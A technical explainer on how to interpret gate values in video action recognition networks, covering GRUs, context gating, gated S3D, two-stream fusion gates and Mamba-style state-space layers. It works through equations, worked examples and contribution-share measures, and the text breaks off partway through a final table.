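# Interpreting gates in video action recognition networks

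## What gates are and where video networks use them

A gate is a small learned function inside a neural network that computes a number from the network's input. The network multiplies another signal by that number, so a value near 0 shuts the signal off and a value near 1 leaves it almost unchanged. Networks that recognise human actions in video often use gates to weigh the current frame against other parts of the video. Because a gate computes a new number for every input, a researcher can plot the numbers under the video and try to infer what the network was using at each moment.

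### From video to features

A video reaches the network as a series of still images, or frames, which many models process in two stages. The first stage, the backbone, is usually a network already trained on images or short clips. It turns each frame, or each short run of frames, into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes what is visible. The second stage combines these vectors over time and outputs a label.

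Lee, Eun and colleagues (2021) give typical sizes in *Learning to Discriminate Information for Online Action Detection*. They sampled video at 24 frames per second and cut it into chunks of 6 frames. For each chunk, the backbone computed 2,048 appearance numbers from the middle frame and 1,024 motion numbers from an estimate of how the pixels move. Each quarter-second of video thus became 3,072 numbers, and the second stage received 16 chunks, or 4 seconds. A gate in the second stage multiplies signals derived from these numbers. Its value applies to a chunk, or to one feature of a chunk, and does not directly show which region of the picture mattered.

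Some networks mix the two stages. In *Gate-Shift Networks for Video Action Recognition*, Sudhakaran, Escalera and Lanz (2019) put gates inside the backbone, where the data still form a feature map, which has one grid of values per channel (roughly, per learned pattern) covering the positions in each frame. A gate there has a separate value for each location. Video transformers instead cut the video into patches that extend over both space and time, and treat each patch as one element of the input (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*).

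### Three tasks

Action recognition assigns a label to a clip already trimmed to the action. The network has the whole clip, so it can use the frames before and after any moment.

De Geest, Gavves and colleagues define online action detection as estimating, at every frame of a video stream, how likely it is that each action on a list is happening now, given only the footage so far (*Online Action Detection*, 2016). Most of a stream shows none of the listed actions. In their example, someone standing up may fill less than 10 seconds of a 20-minute television episode, under 1% of the frames. *OadTR* (2021), which applies a transformer to the task, puts frames without a listed action in a separate class called background.

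Action anticipation means predicting the label of an action that has not started. In *Action-Guided Attention for Video Action Anticipation*, Tai, Casarin and colleagues (2026) predict actions one second ahead in kitchen videos. They point out that several actions can follow the same footage, so the next action is uncertain even to a perfect observer of the past.

The meaning of a gate value depends on the task. Heavy weight on earlier frames is unsurprising in anticipation, where the current frame does not yet show the action to be predicted, but it would need explaining in online detection when the action is under way and clearly visible.

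### The arithmetic of a gate

A typical gate first takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, which gives a number a. It then squeezes a into a fixed range, usually with one of two functions:

- sigmoid: σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), which lies between 0 and 1
- hyperbolic tangent: tanh(a) = (e^a − e^(−a)) / (e^a + e^(−a)), which lies between −1 and 1

Suppose a gate has two inputs with learned weights 1.5 and −1, and a constant of 0. A frame with feature values 2 and 1 gives a weighted sum a = 3 − 1 = 2, and the sigmoid σ(2) is about 0.88. If the gate multiplies a signal of size 10, then 8.8 gets through. Another frame, with feature values 0 and 2, gives a = −2 and a gate value of about 0.12, so 1.2 gets through. The weights are the same for both frames. With tanh in place of the sigmoid, the gate values would be about 0.96 and −0.96, and the second frame would flip the sign of the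 signal instead of shrinking it. Sudhakaran and colleagues chose tanh because negative gate values let their network take differences between neighbouring frames as well as averages.

The range of a gate's values is a design choice, so a reader has to check it. *Learning Gating ConvNet for Two-Stream based Methods in Action Recognition* (2017) describes a gate whose output function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a gate has no upper limit, so a value of 0.9 does not mean "nearly open".

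A gate is usually a vector of values rather than a single number. *Learnable pooling with Context Gating for video classification* (Miech, Laptev and Sivic, 2017) describes gating in general as multiplying a feature vector by a vector of values between 0 and 1, one for each feature. The recurrent network of Lee and colleagues has 512 hidden units, so it has 512 update-gate values for every chunk. Any single curve labelled "the gate" has to condense these values, usually by averaging them. An average of 0.5 could come from 512 half-open gates or from 256 open and 256 shut.

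### How a gate differs from attention

Temporal attention also weights frames, and its plots look much like plots of gates. It takes a weighted sum over frames, using weights that the network computes from the input and that add up to 1. In the usual form, each frame has a key and a value, and the moment in question has a query. Each frame gets a score based on how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each weight then multiplies its frame's value.

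The table applies softmax and a sigmoid gate to the same scores for three frames (rounded to two decimals).

| Scores | Attention weights | Gate values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 |
| −2, −2, −2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 |

When the first frame's score rises from 2 to 4, the other two frames lose two thirds of their attention weight, although their own scores stay the same. Their gate values do not change. In the last row, no frame matches well. The attention weights must still sum to 1, so they are the same as in the first row, but all three gates nearly close.

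An attention weight is always relative to the other frames in the window. Sixteen equally relevant frames get about 0.06 each, whereas a sigmoid gate with a value of 0.06 is almost shut. Gates are independent only in that their values aren't normalized against each other. A gate's inputs may well include a summary of other frames, so a change in those frames can change the gate too.

### Four kinds of gate

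A mixing gate g combines two signals with weights g and 1 − g, so increasing one weight decreases the other. A scaling gate multiplies a single signal channel by channel. A routing gate controls which part of a feature map moves to a neighbouring time step. A skip gate turns the computation for a frame, a channel or a later stage on or off.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), one of the standard building blocks for sequences, contains both a mixing gate and a scaling gate. It works through the video one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a running summary of the steps so far. At each step it forms a candidate for the new state and mixes it with the old one:

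new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

Here z is the update gate, a mixing gate. If the old value is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.1, then z = 0.9 gives a new value of 0.14, close to the candidate, and z = 0.1 gives 0.46, close to the old value. The reset gate is a scaling gate. It multiplies the old state before the candidate is computed from it, so when the reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new input.

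### Three meanings of context

In the literature, "context" means whatever the network weighs the current frame against. In a recurrent network, it is the earlier frames, compressed into the hidden state; in Lee and colleagues' network, these are the 15 chunks before the current one. In the gate-shift design, it is the neighbouring frames, since features move one step forward or backward in time. In Miech and colleagues' network, it is a summary of the whole clip, a single vector pooled from visual and audio features. The network gates the entries of this vector, so a high gate value concerns a feature of the whole video rather than of a current frame.

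A network with gates over time does not necessarily use the order of events. Miech and colleagues trained recurrent networks on YouTube-8M, a collection of about 8 million videos with topic tags, once with the frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. The results were similar, because nearly all the useful signal was in static visual cues. A gate's value in such a network can rise and fall over a video even if the network has learned nothing about sequence.

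### From recurrent units to transformers

Gates came into video models with recurrent units, chiefly the GRU and the older long short-term memory (LSTM). De Geest and colleagues included an LSTM among their baselines in 2016. In 2017 Miech and colleagues applied gating outside the recurrent unit, to pooled features, and called this context gating. The Gating ConvNet, also from 2017, used gating to set the relative weights of an appearance stream and a motion stream. Sudhakaran and colleagues followed with gated time shifts in 2019. Transformers then replaced recurrent units in much of online detection, but gates remained in use. *CAKE* (2026), a paper on faster online detection, describes the earlier GateHUB as using gating to emphasise informative frames in the history and suppress background. In 2026 Tai and colleagues combined attention over past frames with a gate that controls how the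 result is mixed with the current frame.

### Datasets

Four datasets recur in this work.

- EPIC-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of unscripted cooking and other kitchen activity from head-mounted cameras in 45 kitchens. The EPIC-KITCHENS project counts about 90,000 labelled action segments, with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes.
- Something-Something, which Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, has more than 100,000 videos in 174 classes. Each class is a caption template such as "picking something up", where the something may be a shoe.
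- Kinetics consists of YouTube clips of human actions. The first edition had 400 classes with 400 to 1,150 clips each, according to *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017); Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, describe a later one with 700 classes and at least 700 clips in each.
- THUMOS-14 has 413 untrimmed videos with labels for 20 sports actions. Lee and colleagues put the average share of background at 71%.

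Something-Something is the hardest of these to solve from still images, because its labels name the movement but not the object. Sudhakaran and colleagues added gated time shifts to a network that otherwise only averages its frame-by-frame predictions, and accuracy on this dataset rose by 32 percentage points. Because they added the shifts and the gates together, the gain measures the value of exchanging information between frames, not the contribution of the gates alone.

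### Reading a gate as an explanation

For some years, researchers have treated gate values as evidence of why a model produces its output. *Fine-grained Action Segmentation using the Semi-Supervised Action GAN* (2019) reports a gated module's activations over 400 stored past frames as a cook places tomato into a bowl. The activations are higher for recent frames and for a stretch 120 to 240 frames earlier, when the cook put cheese into the bowl. This pattern is plausible, but it is only one example, and a person who already knows the action can find a sensible explanation for many different patterns.

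Lee and colleagues compared gates more systematically by giving each chunk a relevance score of 1 if it showed the current action and 0 if it did not. On sequences where only the last one to five chunks were relevant, the update gate of an ordinary GRU stayed very high at every step. The update gate of their modified unit, whose gates also receive the features of the present chunk, followed the relevance scores. The modified network was also more accurate. Its mean average precision on THUMOS-14, which measures how well a network ranks frames of an action above all other frames, was 50.0%, compared with 46.7% for the GRU.

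This is good evidence that the modified gate tracks the labels, but it doesn't show what any given prediction depended on. The relevance scores come from human annotation, and training pushed the modified unit towards them. One training objective pulled a chunk's features towards those of the present chunk when the two shared a label, and pushed them apart when they did not. The accuracy gain can be attributed only to the redesigned unit as a whole. Later chunks may also overwrite a chunk within a few steps, even if it entered the hidden state through a wide-open update gate.

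Even the direction of the scale varies. In the GRU as Lee and colleagues write it, a value near 1 gives more weight to the new input, but in the mixing gate of Tai and colleagues it gives more weight to the history. Identical curves from the two models would therefore have opposite meanings. When can a researcher use a gate value to tell what the model relied on?

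## Working out from the equation what a gate controls

A gate's equation limits what its values can mean, so a reading starts by writing the equation down. Five questions then do most of the work, and none of them requires running the model:

- What does the gate multiply?
- What, if anything, competes with that signal?
- Which inputs determine the gate's value?
- Along which dimensions does the value vary: time steps, positions in the picture, channels, or only from clip to clip?
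- Which paths carry information around the gate?

Two gates can produce similar plots and differ on every one of these points.

### The two gates of a GRU

Lee and colleagues write the GRU in four steps. Here x_t is the feature vector of chunk t, h_(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous chunk, W₁ to W₆ are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

- reset gate: r_t = σ(W₁ h_(t−1) + W₂ x_t)
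- update gate: z_t = σ(W₃ h_(t−1) + W₄ x_t)
- candidate: c_t = tanh(W₅ x_t + W₆ (r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)))
- new state: h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ c_t

The update gate z multiplies the candidate, and 1 − z multiplies the old state. Every hidden unit has its own z at every step. A low value is easy to interpret. If z is 0 for a unit, that unit keeps its old value and chunk t adds nothing to it. A high value is harder to interpret because the candidate also depends on the old state.

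Suppose a single unit has an old state of 0.5, an input of 0.2, and candidate weights that both equal 1. If the update gate z is 1, the new state equals the candidate. The candidate is tanh(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.60, when the reset gate is 1, and tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, when the reset gate is 0. The update gate is fully open in both cases, but when the reset gate is also open, most of the new value comes from the old state. A plot of the update gate alone doesn't show this, so the reset gate should be plotted next to it.

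An ordinary GRU computes both gates from the old state and chunk t. In online detection, the network has to name the action in the last chunk of its window. When the GRU processes a chunk from three seconds earlier, it has not yet received the last chunk, so the gates can't depend on whether the two chunks show the same action. At most, they can reflect a guess based on the footage up to then. As the equation would lead us to expect, the ordinary GRU's update gate failed to follow the relevance labels in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

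In the modified unit, the update gate depends on chunk t and the present chunk, and the reset gate depends on the old state and the present chunk, so both can compare past with present. When a new chunk arrives, it becomes the present one and the gate values for all the older chunks change, so a plot of these values applies only to one moment of prediction.

Lee and colleagues also trained an intermediate version that changes only the inputs to the gates. On THUMOS-14, it scored 48.6%, compared with 46.7% for the GRU, which accounts for 1.9 of the 3.3 points that the full unit gained. The other 1.4 points came with a layer that learns action-specific features. A simple recurrent unit without gates scored 45.5%. The ranking was the same on TVSeries, a set of 27 television episodes with 30 labelled actions. There, the simple unit scored 79.9%, the GRU 81.3%, the intermediate version 83.4% and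 the full unit 84.7%, on a version of the measure that corrects for the rarity of action frames. Because the intermediate version changed both gates at once, its gain can't be attributed to either gate alone.

### When 1 means "keep the past"

The GRU's update gate and the mixing gate of Tai and colleagues use opposite conventions, but for a sigmoid gate both conventions describe the same networks. Because σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), a programmer can flip the sign of every weight inside the gate, swap z with 1 − z in the mixing step, and get the same output. The reader therefore can't infer a model's convention from its accuracy or behaviour, and has to check in the equation or the code whether z or 1 − z multiplies the old state.

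The name of a gate is a poor guide too. Lee and colleagues built a second recurrent unit for action anticipation, and it has a forget gate f:

h_t = f_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ tanh(W m_t)

The vector m_t combines a chunk's visual features with the action label that the detection network predicted for it. When the forget gate f is 1, the unit forgets nothing, but the update gate z still admits new input. The two gates are now separate and need not add up to 1, so the unit can keep most of the old state and add most of the new input (both gates at 0.9) or discard most of each (both at 0.1). A forget gate value of 0.9 therefore doesn't determine how much weight the current chunk gets.

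The same unit contains a mixing gate s, which weights the visual features by s and the features of the predicted label by 1 − s. A high s gives more weight to the visual features than to the label features, but does not directly control the balance between past and present information.

### Context gating rescales a summary of the clip

Miech and colleagues gate the pooled vector X, which has 1,024 entries in their main comparison:

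Y = σ(WX + b) ⊙ X

The gates multiply X. A high value for one gate doesn't force the others down, so all 1,024 can be near 1 at once. No gate can exceed 1, so the layer can only shrink features. Each gate depends on every entry of X and has one value per clip.

Miech and colleagues' motivating example is a skiing video. Trees fill the picture and the features for trees respond strongly, but people tag such a video with skiing and snow. If the weights from the skiing and snow features to the tree gate are negative, the gate closes whenever all three occur together. They offer this only as an illustration of what the layer can learn.

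Another set of gates follows the classifier, where each entry of X is the score of a label. These gates are unusually easy to interpret because each one scales the score of a named label, and the weights in W show which other labels open or close it. This works only because the gates multiply X directly. The gated linear unit, an earlier design from language modelling, computes σ(W₁X + b₁) ⊙ (W₂X + b₂). It mixes the entries of X before gating them, so each gate no longer corresponds to a single label.

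When a feature helps set its own gate, the gate value does not measure how the output responds to that feature. Suppose a feature x is multiplied by the gate σ(−x). At x = 2, the gate is 0.12 and the output is 0.24. At x = 3, the gate is 0.05 and the output is 0.14. Increasing x from 2 to 3 therefore lowers the output, even though the gate stays positive.

In 2017, Miech and colleagues measured the gain from gating on YouTube-8M using global average precision, which ranks the top 20 labels from each video in a single list. With one of their pooling methods, the score was 82.2% without gates, 82.7% with a gate after pooling, and 83.0% with a second gate after the classifier. Replacing the gate after pooling with a gated linear unit, with no gate after the classifier, gave 82.4%. Context gating improved all four of their clustering-based pooling methods by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but lowered the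 performance of the GRU and the LSTM.

### The gated S3D network gives every frame the same gate

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, moved this kind of gate inside the backbone. Their S3D network processes a clip with pairs of filters, one that works across the picture and one that works across time. In the gated version, a gate follows each of the filters across time:

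Y = σ(W pool(X) + b) ⊙ X

X now has a value for every time step, position and channel. The pool function averages X over all time steps and positions, leaving one number per channel. The sigmoid turns these numbers into one gate per channel, and the network copies each gate to every time step and position.

Suppose a channel has the values 8, 0, 0, 0 at four time steps in one clip and 2, 2, 2, 2 in another. Its average is 2 in both, so if the other channels also have equal averages in the two clips, the gates are identical. If this channel's gate is 0.88, the gated values are 7.04, 0, 0, 0 in the first clip and 1.76 at every step in the second. The single strong frame still dominates the first clip, but the difference between time steps comes entirely from X. A plot of the gate over time is a flat line in both clips, so it can't be used to work out which frame mattered.

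The filters across time act on X before the gate does, so X can contain features that depend on the order of frames, such as one that responds to movement from left to right. A gate can open or close for such a feature, but it can't mark when the movement happened.

Xie and colleagues call the copied gate an attention map. Temporal attention can compare frames because its weights differ from frame to frame and add up to a fixed total, but the copied gate has neither property. They also tried averaging over space alone, which would leave a separate gate for each time step, and over time alone. Averaging over both gave better results, so they kept that version, whose gate carries no information about individual frames.

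The gates raised top-1 accuracy, the share of clips for which the highest-scoring class is correct, from 72.2% to 74.7% on Kinetics and from 47.3% to 48.2% on Something-Something. Newer networks have long since passed these scores. The gates also increased the number of parameters from 8.8 million to 11.6 million, so some of the gain could come from the added capacity.

The gain was larger on Kinetics, where order matters less than on Something-Something. Xie and colleagues tested a related network without gates on reversed videos, and its accuracy stayed at 71.1% on Kinetics but fell from 45.8% to 15.2% on Something-Something. The larger gain on Kinetics fits a gate that selects features rather than moments, though two datasets are too few to establish the link.

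### Weighing appearance against motion

A two-stream network consists of two complete networks. One takes ordinary frames, and the other takes optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. Each produces a score for every class, and the usual way to combine them is a fixed weighted average. *Learning Gating ConvNet for Two-Stream based Methods in Action Recognition* replaces the fixed weights with gates:

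combined scores = w₁ × appearance scores + w₂ × motion scores

A third network computes w₁ and w₂ from the intermediate feature maps of both streams. Its output function is ReLU, so the two weights need not add up to 1, and raising w₁ does not lower w₂ as it would in a mixing gate.

The gates act on raw scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Because the weights have no fixed total, their overall level can change, which affects only how confident the prediction is. Suppose two classes have appearance scores of 4 and 2 and motion scores of 1 and 2. With both weights at 0.5, the combined scores are 2.5 and 2, and the leading class gets a probability of 0.62. With both weights at 1, the combined scores are 5 and 4, and the probability rises to 0.73, although the balance between the streams is the same. A reader who wants to know that balance should use the ratio of the weights.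 Even the ratio is incomplete if one stream tends to produce larger scores than the other.

During training, the network averages the gate outputs over three segments of the video, which gives a single pair of weights for the whole clip. At test time, it combines the streams separately at each of 25 sampled positions. Plotting the weights over those positions would compare appearance with motion at each moment, but would not compare the moments with one another.

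The gating network's learned weights varied little. On the validation videos, the appearance weight ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7, and neither stream ever had a weight of zero. In three published examples, the appearance stream was right and the motion stream was wrong. A fixed ratio of 1 to 1.5 in favour of motion produced the wrong label, while the gates gave appearance more weight and produced the right one. These are selected cases, and the average effect is much smaller.

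That average effect comes from UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 clips in 101 action classes. On one of its three standard splits, accuracy rose from 93.81% with the best fixed weights to 94.11% with gates. That 0.3-point gain would be only 40 clips even if the test covered the entire dataset. Across the other four combinations of backbone and training method, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.38 points. Training the gating network to classify actions as well as set the weights brought the average over the three splits to 94.5%, compared with 94.0% for TSN, the two-stream model to which the paper adds its gates. On the split where gates reached 94.11%, a softmax gate, whose weights do add up to 1, reached 94.05%, so a gate with a more readable scale would have lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points.

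### Selective state-space layers

Since 2023, gated recurrence has returned in a new form. A state-space layer keeps a hidden state h that changes in continuous time at the rate Ah + Bx, where x is the input, and the layer outputs Ch. To process a sequence of frames, the layer advances h in steps of length Δ. In older versions, training fixes A, B, C and Δ, so the layer handles every input the same way. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made Δ, B and C depend on the input and called the result selective. A long step lets the old state decay and the new input build up, while a short step leaves the state almost unchanged.

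Gu and Dao prove that, in a simple case, this layer is a mixing gate. The proof is short if one starts from the step-by-step form in *PerfMamba* (2025), an analysis of the layer's computing costs. When the state is a single number, one step multiplies the old state by exp(ΔA) and the input by B(exp(ΔA) − 1)/A. Set A = −1 and B = 1. Let a be a weighted sum of the input features, and let Δ = ln(1 + e^a), a function known as softplus that keeps the step length positive. The two weights become:

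- on the old state: exp(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^a) = 1 − σ(a)
- on the input: 1 − exp(−Δ) = σ(a)

Writing g_t for σ(a) gives

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

For a = 2, the step length is about 2.13 and g is about 0.88, so the new state is 0.88 times the input plus 0.12 times the old state.

As in Lee and colleagues' GRU, a high value favours the new input. Descriptions in words can obscure this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the sigmoid term as a weight that controls how past information contributes to the output. A reader might take this to mean that a high value brings in more of the past, but in the equation above it brings in less.

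The special case is easier to interpret than a GRU because the input itself replaces the candidate. The input carries nothing over from the old state, so g = 1 erases the past. Applying the equation repeatedly also gives an explicit weight for each earlier frame, computed from the gate values. However, the gate is simpler than a GRU's because it depends on x_t alone, so a single layer cannot open its gate in response to a conflict between the current frame and the stored state.

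A full Mamba layer differs from the special case. Each channel has several state entries, which share one Δ but have their own values of A. With Δ = 0.5 and B = 1, an entry with A = −0.1 keeps 0.95 of its old value and takes in 0.49 of the input, while an entry with A = −4 keeps 0.14 and takes in 0.22. The same Δ therefore preserves most of one entry's old value and erases most of the other's, and the weights on the old value and the input no longer add up to 1. B also controls what enters the state, and C controls what is read out of it, so a frame with a large Δ still adds little to the state if B is close to 0.

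Gu and Dao compute the input-dependent part of Δ as a single number per time step and copy it to all channels, reasoning that every channel should ignore an irrelevant input. Only a learned constant differs between channels. A researcher can therefore plot that number directly, but would first have to condense the 512 values of the update gate in Lee and colleagues' GRU.

The layer's output also depends on components outside the recurrence. In *VideoSEMA*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the output as C_t h_t + D ⊙ x_t, where D is a learned vector. If Δ is near 0, the current input has almost no effect on the state, but it still reaches the output through D. The simplified Mamba layer in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) has another gate after the recurrence, which scales the state's entire contribution, including both past and current inputs. In the block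 diagram of *PerfMamba*, a convolution comes before the state-space step, so x_t already combines neighbouring steps, and a residual connection adds the block's input back to its output.

### State-space layers in video models

Video researchers now use state-space layers for several tasks. *StretchySnake* (2025) applies them to action recognition, *MambaTAD* (2025) to finding where actions start and end in long videos, and *TSkel-Mamba* (2025) to recognising actions from a skeleton, the tracked joints of a body. In each of these models, what counts as "the past" depends on the order in which the layer scans its input.

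Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PKS⁴*, explain why this is a problem for models that cut every frame into patches and join all the patches into one sequence. With 196 patches per frame, only one step in 196 crosses from one frame to the next, so most gate values weigh one part of a frame against another. Zeng and colleagues instead run a separate scan along time at each position in the frame, using the same learned weights at every position. Each gate value then belongs to one position at one time step, and the old state holds only earlier time steps.

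Information can still bypass the gate in their design. Before the scan, the model adds information to each patch by comparing it with neighbouring frames, so the "current" input already contains some context. After the scan, it adds the scan's output to the original patch features. Each frame also has a separate summary vector, which exchanges information with adjacent frames through a small convolution that bypasses the scan. Zeng and colleagues report that the model uses about a tenth of the training compute of pure state-space video models, but this result is for the whole design, not for its gates.

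*PAM-Mamba* (2026) detects overlapping actions in untrimmed video. It scans each sequence both forwards and backwards, because a forward scan gives the frames at the edge of an action no information about what follows. In the backward scan, the old state summarises later frames, so a low gate value gives more weight to those frames. Any plot of gate values from such a model needs a separately labelled curve for each scan direction.

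A network can be called Mamba-like without having a gate of this kind. Tran and colleagues use the term for their network because it keeps the layout of Mamba's blocks, but it combines frames by softmax attention, so it has attention weights over time and no recurrent gate to interpret.

The direction of the scale can also flip within this family. *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core* (2026) presents a model that looks for unusual events in a live stream, with the update

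s_t = (ā ⊙ g_t) ⊙ s_(t−1) + u_t

Here s is the state, u_t is the new input after a linear transformation, and ā is a learned constant for each state entry. The gate depends on both the input and the old state but multiplies only the old state, so a high value keeps the past. ā also limits how much is kept, so a gate of 0.5 with ā = 0.9 keeps 0.45 of the old state. The new input always enters at full strength, so the gate can discard the past but not the current frame. Its name in the paper is the event-boundary gate, but its value is designed to fall when an event begins. In Mamba's special case, a reset of the state appears as a peak instead.

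### The gates compared

The table lists what a reader can infer from each equation. "High" means near the top of the range, or large if the range has no upper limit.

| Gate | Range | Meaning of a high value | What the gate cannot express |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU update gate | 0 to 1 | Take the candidate, which may itself contain the past | In an ordinary GRU, whether a chunk is relevant to a later one |
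| GRU reset gate | 0 to 1 | Let the old state into the candidate | How much of the candidate enters the new state |
| Forget gate in Lee and colleagues' anticipation unit | 0 to 1 | Keep the past | How much of the current chunk enters |
| Context gating | 0 to 1 | Leave a feature of the whole clip nearly unchanged | Any difference between frames |
| Gated S3D | 0 to 1 | Leave a channel nearly unchanged at every time step | Which frame or which part of the picture mattered |
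| Two-stream gate | 0 upwards | Give more weight to that stream's class scores | Which moment mattered; the balance of the streams, unless read as a ratio |
| Mamba, special case (g) | 0 to 1 | Take the current input and forget the past | Within one layer, a conflict between the input and the state |
| Mamba, full layer (Δ) | above 0 | Forget faster, at a rate that differs between state entries | How much of the input B admits and how much of the state C releases |
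| Event-boundary gate | 0 to 1 | Keep the past, up to a fixed limit | That the current frame should be ignored |

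## Turning a gate value into a share of the output

The equation of a mixing gate shows which signal gets the larger weight, but not which supplies more of the output, because the signals also vary in size. A branch's contribution is what it adds to the output after gating, and a researcher has to compute it from both the gate value and the signal the gate multiplies.

### The size of each branch

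Take a mixing gate that weighs a history component h against a current component e:

o = g h + (1 − g) e

As a made-up example, let g = 0.7, h = 0.2 and e = 1.0. History adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the current frame adds 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. History has more than twice the weight of the current frame but supplies only 32% of the output. With these values of h and e, g would have to exceed 0.83 for history to supply more than half.

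The same problem arises with attention, whose weights also multiply vectors of varying size. Researchers had mostly compared the weights alone until Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed comparing the norms of the weighted vectors. A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the language model BERT, the marker that separates two passages gets very large attention weights but contributes little, because its vectors before weighting tend to be short where the weights are large (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, the weight and the norm before weighting were almost unrelated (−0.06). In a German–English translation model, using the norms of the weighted vectors also matched words to their translations more accurately than using the weights alone.

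A gate's history share can take the same form:

history share = ‖g ⊙ h‖ / (‖g ⊙ h‖ + ‖(1 − g) ⊙ e‖)

This copies a ratio from *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021). The ratio compares what a word's vector takes from surrounding words with what it keeps of itself. In the standard-sized BERT, attention weights alone put the share from context at 97.1%. Using norms lowered it to 85.2%. Counting the residual connection, which adds each word's own vector back after attention, lowered it to 22.3%, and counting the normalisation layer that follows lowered it to 18.8%. Most of the correction came from the residual connection, which attention weights do not cover, so a gate's share also needs to include any path around the gate.

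When a gate has a separate value for each channel, the multiplication has to come before any averaging. Suppose a network has two channels, with h = (0.1, 1) and e = (1, 1). Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 give a history share of 13%, and swapping them raises it to 50%, although the average gate is 0.5 in both cases.

Tai and colleagues plot average gating ratios for their anticipation model, which has a mixing gate of this kind, but they don't plot the lengths of the two branches' vectors alongside them. Their encoder ends in a layer that gives every frame's feature vector the same length, so the current branch's vectors have a constant length. The history branch has no such layer. If its vectors shrink while the gate rises, history's share of the output can stay the same or even fall, and the plotted ratios wouldn't show it.

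Video researchers also use attention weights directly as evidence of importance. *STAA* (2024) scores each frame in a video transformer by aggregating attention weights over patches and heads. Two frames with equal weights get the same importance score, even if one has much larger value vectors.

### Branches that reinforce or cancel

Norms don't account for direction. Suppose that, after gating, history contributes (0.6, 0) and the current frame contributes (−0.2, 0.3), so the output is (0.4, 0.3). The norms of the two contributions are 0.60 and 0.36, which gives history a share of 62%. This share doesn't reflect that the current frame partly cancels history in the first channel.

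Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for direction by measuring how far each part points along the output:

signed share = ⟨o, part⟩ / ‖o‖²

The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The signed shares of all parts sum to 1, and a part that opposes the output has a negative share. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define the measure for attention, but the algebra holds for any sum of vectors, including the two branches of a gate. In the example, history's signed share is 0.24 / 0.25 = 96%, and the current frame's is 4%.

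They tested the measure in four language models by setting the value vectors of selected tokens (words or pieces of words) to zero and recording how much predictions worsened. Removing the tokens with the largest shares, whether positive or negative, did more damage than removing those ranked highest by attention weight or by norm. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens did less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight explained 45% of the variation in signed share among tokens after the first, and attention weight times alignment with the output explained 83%. The removal test is good evidence because it measures an effect on the model's predictions, but nobody has yet repeated it on the gates of a video network.

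A part with a small share of the output can still be necessary. In the two-channel example, the current frame's signed share is only 4%, but removing it changes the output from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.6, 0), a turn of about 37 degrees. The same can happen in language models, where many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found in five models that this token's value vector typically has only 5% to 30% of the usual length and tends to point slightly against the others. Yet when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank this vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions steadily worsened.

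*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduces another measure, ALTI, which treats a part as more important the closer it is to the output. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) explains that ALTI calculates this distance by adding up the absolute differences between entries. In the example, history is 0.5 from the output and the current frame is 0.6, so the two parts look almost equally important. For the same two vectors, history leads by a wide margin on signed share, by less on norms, and only slightly on distance, so a researcher who reports a share should name the measure.

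The layer after the gate can also change the sizes of the parts. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean over channels from every entry, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) show that the normalised sum splits exactly into one term per part, plus the offset, provided that every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole. Suppose the history part is (0.5, 0.5) and the current part is (0.4, 0). History has the larger norm, 0.71 against 0.40, but subtracting the means leaves (0, 0) and (0.2, −0.2), so the history part contributes nothing to the normalised output.

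It therefore makes sense to measure shares after the normalisation. An exact split is no longer possible beyond the next nonlinear function, which in Tai and colleagues' classifier is a ReLU immediately after the layer normalisation.

### Later gates shrink earlier frames

In a recurrent network, a frame enters the state through its own gate and then passes through every later gate. Take again the linear recurrence from Mamba's special case:

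h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

Substituting the equation into itself gives the weight of frame t in the final state h_T:

weight of frame t = g_t × (1 − g_(t+1)) × … × (1 − g_T)

The table works this out for four frames with made-up gate values.

| | Gate | Fraction that survives later gates | Weight at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | – | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.065 |
| Frame 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.016 |
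| Frame 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.729 |
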